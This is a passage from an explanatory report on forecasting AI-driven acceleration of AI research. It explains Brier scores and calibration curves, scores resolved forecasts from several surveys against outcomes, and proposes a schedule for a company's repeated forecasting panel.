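Forecasters would then give the probability that the share is 50% or less. By contrast, someone who had predicted that AI would "double our productivity" could have claimed success in April by citing the 4× poll, and a critic could have disputed the claim by citing Greenblatt's 1.55×.

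A forecast also needs a dated baseline, because "twice as fast" could be right for one baseline and wrong for another. METR found that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in the period since October 2025, compared with the 19 months before it. Cotra describes the baseline as the previous twelve months, and AP (2026) reported that development was about twice as fast as a year earlier.

For a 2025 pilot survey, METR (2025) and the Forecasting Research Institute wrote an unusually careful question about research speed-up. They asked for the chance that, in some two-year period before 2029, effective compute would grow by at least the same factor as in the six years from the start of 2018. Effective compute treats better algorithms as extra computing power. If a new model uses twice as much computing power as its predecessor, and its algorithms need half as much for the same performance,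 effective compute has grown fourfold.

A "yes" to the question therefore requires the growth rate to triple. For example, if effective compute had grown tenfold a year, it would have grown a millionfold in six years. A "yes" would then require a millionfold increase in two years, or a thousandfold each year.

The method of judging is the weakest part of the question. No single benchmark can compare models that differ so much in ability, so the definition relies on a hypothetical panel of experts who would compare the models' economic value. Some participants also seem to have understood the definitions differently.

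Data sources can change or disappear before a question resolves. Epoch AI describes several examples from a survey by AI Digest, an AI newsletter publisher, that asked people to forecast events in 2025. OpenAI dropped persuasion from its list of tracked risks, which left one question without an answer. Another question gave a starting revenue figure that was already months old. People who run surveys should decide beforehand when to cancel a question and which source to use if the first one fails.

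AI companies have much better data for scoring these forecasts than outsiders do. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) lists measures that companies could share, such as how fast their algorithms improve and what share of technical advances AI produces. It also estimates that research productivity has risen roughly 9% with each one-point gain on the Epoch Capabilities Index since coding agents appeared, and calculates that 15% would be enough for progress to keep accelerating without more staff or chips. The gain per point would be useful to forecast, but the 9% estimate relies on engineers' reported gains, so it includes any errors in those reports.

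### The Brier score

A scoring rule gives a forecast a number once the outcome is known. The rule is proper if forecasters expect their best score when they state the probability they actually believe. The best-known proper rule for yes-or-no questions is the Brier score:

*B* = (*f* − *o*)²

Here *f* is the forecast probability, and *o* is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. Someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25.

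Suppose two engineers forecast whether a trial will show at least a twofold speed-up, and it does. The engineer who gave that outcome a 10% chance scores (0.1 − 1)², or 0.81, and the one who gave it 60% scores (0.6 − 1)², or 0.16.

Squaring the error is what makes the rule proper. An engineer who believes the chance is 70% and says so expects a score of 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49, or 0.21. If they claim to be certain, they expect 0.30, which is worse. Without the squaring, honesty would give an expected score of 0.42 and false certainty 0.30, so exaggerating would pay. (A proper rule doesn't remove other motives. An engineer who badly wants a model released may accept a poor score.)

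For a multiplier, the surveyor can ask for the chance that it will exceed each of several levels, then average the scores. Suppose an engineer gives an 80% chance of more than 1.5×, 40% of more than 2× and 10% of more than 3×. If the trial shows 1.8×, the three scores are 0.04, 0.16 and 0.01, which average 0.07.

### Calibration curves

Suppose one engineer gives an event a 10% chance, another gives it 60%, and it happens. The second engineer gets the better Brier score but may not be the better forecaster. If the true chance was 10%, the first engineer's expected score was 0.09 and the second's was 0.34 (lower is better), yet the second would still score better one time in ten. A single outcome is therefore very weak evidence about calibration.

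To draw a calibration curve, the surveyor groups many forecasts by stated probability and plots the share of each group's events that happened against that probability. For a perfectly calibrated forecaster, the points lie on the diagonal.

Suppose someone gives 20 events a 10% chance each, and five of them happen. A well-calibrated forecaster would see five or more only about 4% of the time, so this person probably sets low probabilities too low. As with seed questions, this calculation assumes the events are independent, but one unexpectedly strong model can cause a dozen questions about AI to resolve the same way.

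The curve also doesn't show whether forecasters can tell likely events from unlikely ones. If 30% of events happen, someone who says 30% every time is perfectly calibrated, but their forecasts don't help anyone judge which events are more likely. The surveyor should therefore report the average Brier score with the curve.

### Forecasts that have resolved

The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* scores the first 38 questions to resolve from a 2022 tournament. The 169 participants were domain experts and superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate forecasts. Both groups gave low probabilities to the AI results that occurred:

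| Result | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH, a mathematics benchmark | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU, a test of academic knowledge | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a reading test | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

If each result counts as an event that happened, the average Brier scores are 0.82 for superforecasters and 0.58 for experts. This test is harsh because it sets each threshold at whatever AI achieved, but a well-calibrated forecaster would still average about 0.33.

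The experts' advantage did not hold across all 38 questions, on which the two groups were about equally accurate. Both were too optimistic about climate technology. Individual forecasters also failed to beat the simple rules of predicting no change or extending the current trend. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate than a typical individual's, but it didn't beat the trend rule. A company should therefore use its panel's median and compare it with a trend line.

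The 421 people who took AI Digest's survey predicted benchmark results more accurately. Most had some experience in AI, usually five years or less, and half expected AI to outperform people at every task by 2030.

| Quantity at the end of 2025 | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research tasks; human experts score 1) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 88% | 80.9% |
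| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |

The outdated starting figure explains only part of the revenue error. Many forecasters expected revenue to double or triple, and it grew about 4.8-fold.

The survey also asked whether OpenAI would raise its risk ratings for its models. The median forecasts were 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for model autonomy, and 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. OpenAI raised all three, so the median forecasts had an average Brier score of 0.26, about what answering 50% every time would have scored. Three outcomes are far too few to judge anyone's calibration.

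Benchmark scores are also easier to forecast than AI's effect on research. Epoch AI notes that RE-Bench tasks give quick, clear feedback, whereas real AI research involves millions of lines of code and much messier problems. Forecasts of actual speed-up have a worse record so far. In METR's first trial, the developers and both groups of outside experts predicted that AI would save time, but it slowed the developers down.

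### Forecasts with a provisional answer

METR's assessment of Anthropic is the closest thing to an outcome for several forecasts about 2026. It estimates a speed-up of about 2×, but the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 1.3× to 3×.

Greenblatt's forecast of 1.15× to 1.3×, which Mowshowitz reports, looks too low, though its upper end meets the lower end of METR's range. The forecast has no probability attached, so its Brier score can't be calculated.

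In Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, Greenblatt wrote that he had expected progress in 2026 to be a bit slower than in 2025 but now expected it to be faster. One reason for his earlier underestimate was that he had thought AI could handle easy-to-check tasks about four times as long as those in METR's test suite, when the true factor seemed to be around 20.

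In the AI Futures Project's *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) infer from METR's figures that AI is speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive of their model's forecasts had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November. If 1.7 is right, that forecast has a Brier score of at least 0.92, where 0 is perfect and 1 is the worst possible.

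But if progress were only 1.3 times as fast and AI caused 80% of the increase, AI's contribution would be 1.24×, and the same forecast would score less than 0.002. A judge can't choose between these scores without a better measurement, so the resolution rule should also specify how to treat an uncertain result.

### Forecasts still open

Anthropic told the White House in March 2025 that it expected "powerful AI" by late 2026 or early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* quotes its definition of the term as systems that match or exceed Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines. In that post, Ryan Greenblatt was sceptical of the prediction and wrote an operational definition of it. Anthropic's original statement gave a date but no probability, and it didn't specify what data would be used to score the prediction or who would judge it.

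| Forecast | Made | Date to check |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: powerful AI | March 2025 | Early 2027 |
| METR's survey of technical workers: median value multiplier of 2.5× | February–April 2026 | March 2027 |
| Lifland and colleagues: AI researchers good enough to replace a company's human ones, probably in 2027 | November 2026 | End of 2027 |
| METR's 2025 pilot: 20% chance (experts) or 8% (superforecasters) that growth in effective compute triples | 2025 | Start of 2029 |

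The technical workers expected their gains to grow more slowly than before. They reported that their multiplier rose from 1.3× to 2× over the previous year. Another increase of 0.7 would bring it to 2.7×, and another rise by the same proportion would bring it to 3.1×. Their forecast of 2.5× is below both. Since simple trend rules were hard to beat in the 2022 tournament, 2.5× may be too low, at least as a prediction of what they will report.

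METR's pilot had only eight experts and ten superforecasters. If growth triples, the experts' median of 20% will score 0.64 and the superforecasters' 8% will score 0.85. If it doesn't, the scores will be 0.04 and 0.01. Anthropic's recent doubling is not enough for a "yes", because a company that spent one year at twice the old rate would need to spend the next at four times the old rate to average a tripling over two years. METR's recent assessment also used a different baseline and measure.

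Participants in the pilot also said what evidence would change their minds. If AI outperformed human researchers on open-ended, month-long projects, the experts' median forecast would barely move, to 20.5%, but the superforecasters' would rise to 18%. Neither group would change its forecast much if AI beat people on RE-Bench, whose tasks take about a day. For a company choosing which tests to run, such conditional forecasts may be more useful than the headline probability, although they can be scored only if the condition comes true.

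### Framing effects

The wording of a question can change a forecast more than a year of news does. In the survey of AI researchers by Grace and colleagues, the forecast date for automating every occupation was 69 years later than the date for automating every task. Occupations consist of tasks, so the date for occupations should have been no later than the date for tasks.

The forecast for tasks was 13 years earlier than in the previous year's survey. If one survey had asked about tasks and the next about occupations, the change in wording would have hidden this shift.

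The form of the answer also affects forecasts. In its 2016 survey, the same research group found that people gave later forecasts when asked for the probability of an event by a fixed year than when asked for the year it would reach a fixed probability. An AI company could see the same effect if it asked half its staff "How likely is a 2× value multiplier by December?" and the other half "When will a 2× value multiplier become more likely than not?"

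A repeated survey should keep the same wording. Once a year, the surveyor can give a random half of respondents an equivalent question in different words. If the two halves' forecasts differ by more than forecasts have moved since the last survey, that movement is weak evidence that anything has changed.

### Insiders and outsiders

Staff at AI laboratories see unreleased models but have a stake in the answer. Nobody appears to have published a comparison of their probability forecasts about research speed-up with those of outsiders, scored on the same questions.

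The events of 2026 somewhat favour insiders' forecasts, since METR's findings surprised many outsiders and, according to Mowshowitz, METR's own team. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) wrote that AI was already much better at AI research than he had realised. He took this as strong evidence that full automation was closer, but only moderate evidence that progress would keep accelerating afterwards.

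Insiders who were right are easy to find once the result is known. Anthropic's April estimate also looks too conservative. It implied that doubling progress would take an uplift of about 40×, but staff were reporting only about 12× when METR found that progress had roughly doubled.

The Forecasting Research Institute repeatedly surveys a panel for forecasts of AI progress. Its *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that experts and superforecasters usually agree, and that experts tend to predict more progress when the two groups disagree. Such comparisons are limited evidence about staff forecasts, because most experts don't work with unreleased models.

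In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the median forecast for when AI will complete eight-hour software tasks with 80% success on METR's benchmark was 2028 among superforecasters, 2030 among experts and 2037 among the public. Greenblatt's finding about very large tasks suggests that AI may reach this level before 2028, at least on work that is easy to check.

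### A schedule for a repeated panel

A company could test whether its staff forecast more accurately than outsiders by having about ten staff and ten outside forecasters answer the same questions four times a year. The staff could be the panel that estimates the company-wide multiplier. Six questions are probably enough, and they might cover the result of a randomised trial, the company's capability index, the rate at which staff revert AI-written code, and the median answer to the next staff survey.

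| Month | Panel | Organiser |
|---|---|---|
| January | Estimates the current multiplier, with a range; forecasts the six quantities for April and for the following January | Gives a sealed copy to an outside reviewer |
| April, July, October | Repeats the estimate; makes new forecasts for three and twelve months ahead | Resolves the forecasts that are due; shows each member their score, the panel's median and the trend rule's score |
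| Following January | Starts the next cycle | Resolves the first twelve-month forecasts; publishes scores for staff and outsiders and a first calibration curve |

The dates should stay fixed regardless of what the company launches. Outsiders should see the same records as staff where confidentiality allows. Where it doesn't, a difference in scores between the two groups could come from better information, better judgement or both.

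The three-month questions will produce 24 outcomes a year. Adding panel members makes the median steadier but doesn't add outcomes, so the calibration curve will be rough for at least two years. Good scores over three months also don't show whose forecast for 2029 to believe. In the 2022 tournament, forecasters' short-term accuracy was almost uncorrelated with their views on long-term risks.

Some members will leave before their forecasts resolve. The organiser should still score those forecasts and keep them in the published record. Otherwise, the panel will appear to improve whenever a poor forecaster quits.
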